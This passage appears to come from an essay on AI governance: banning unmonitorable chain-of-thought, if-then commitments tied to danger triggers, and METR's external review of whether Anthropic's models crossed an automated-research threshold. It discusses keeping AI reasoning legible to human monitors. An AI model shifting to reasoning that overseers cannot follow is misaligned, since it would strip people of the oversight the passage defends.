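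Some binding limits may also be easy enough to adopt early. In the July interview, Ord said we should ban "unmonitorable chain-of-thought today", meaning that developers shouldn't build models whose step-by-step reasoning people can't follow. Developers would give up less if the ban came while their main products still reason in ordinary language than if it came after they had switched to a faster, unreadable form of reasoning.

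If–then commitments are another compromise. A company or government decides now what it will do if a test shows a particular danger, and until then it has to do little more than run the tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the work of machine learning researchers, because without one each step may seem too small to justify a response.

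Anthropic's recent experience shows how hard it is to tell when a trigger has been reached. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, to roughly double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet that threshold. Cotra, reading METR's report a few days later, thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

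A law could let an outside evaluator decide when a company has crossed such a line. METR has shown that outsiders can do much of this work, but it needed an invitation from Anthropic, which also chose what the public could read.
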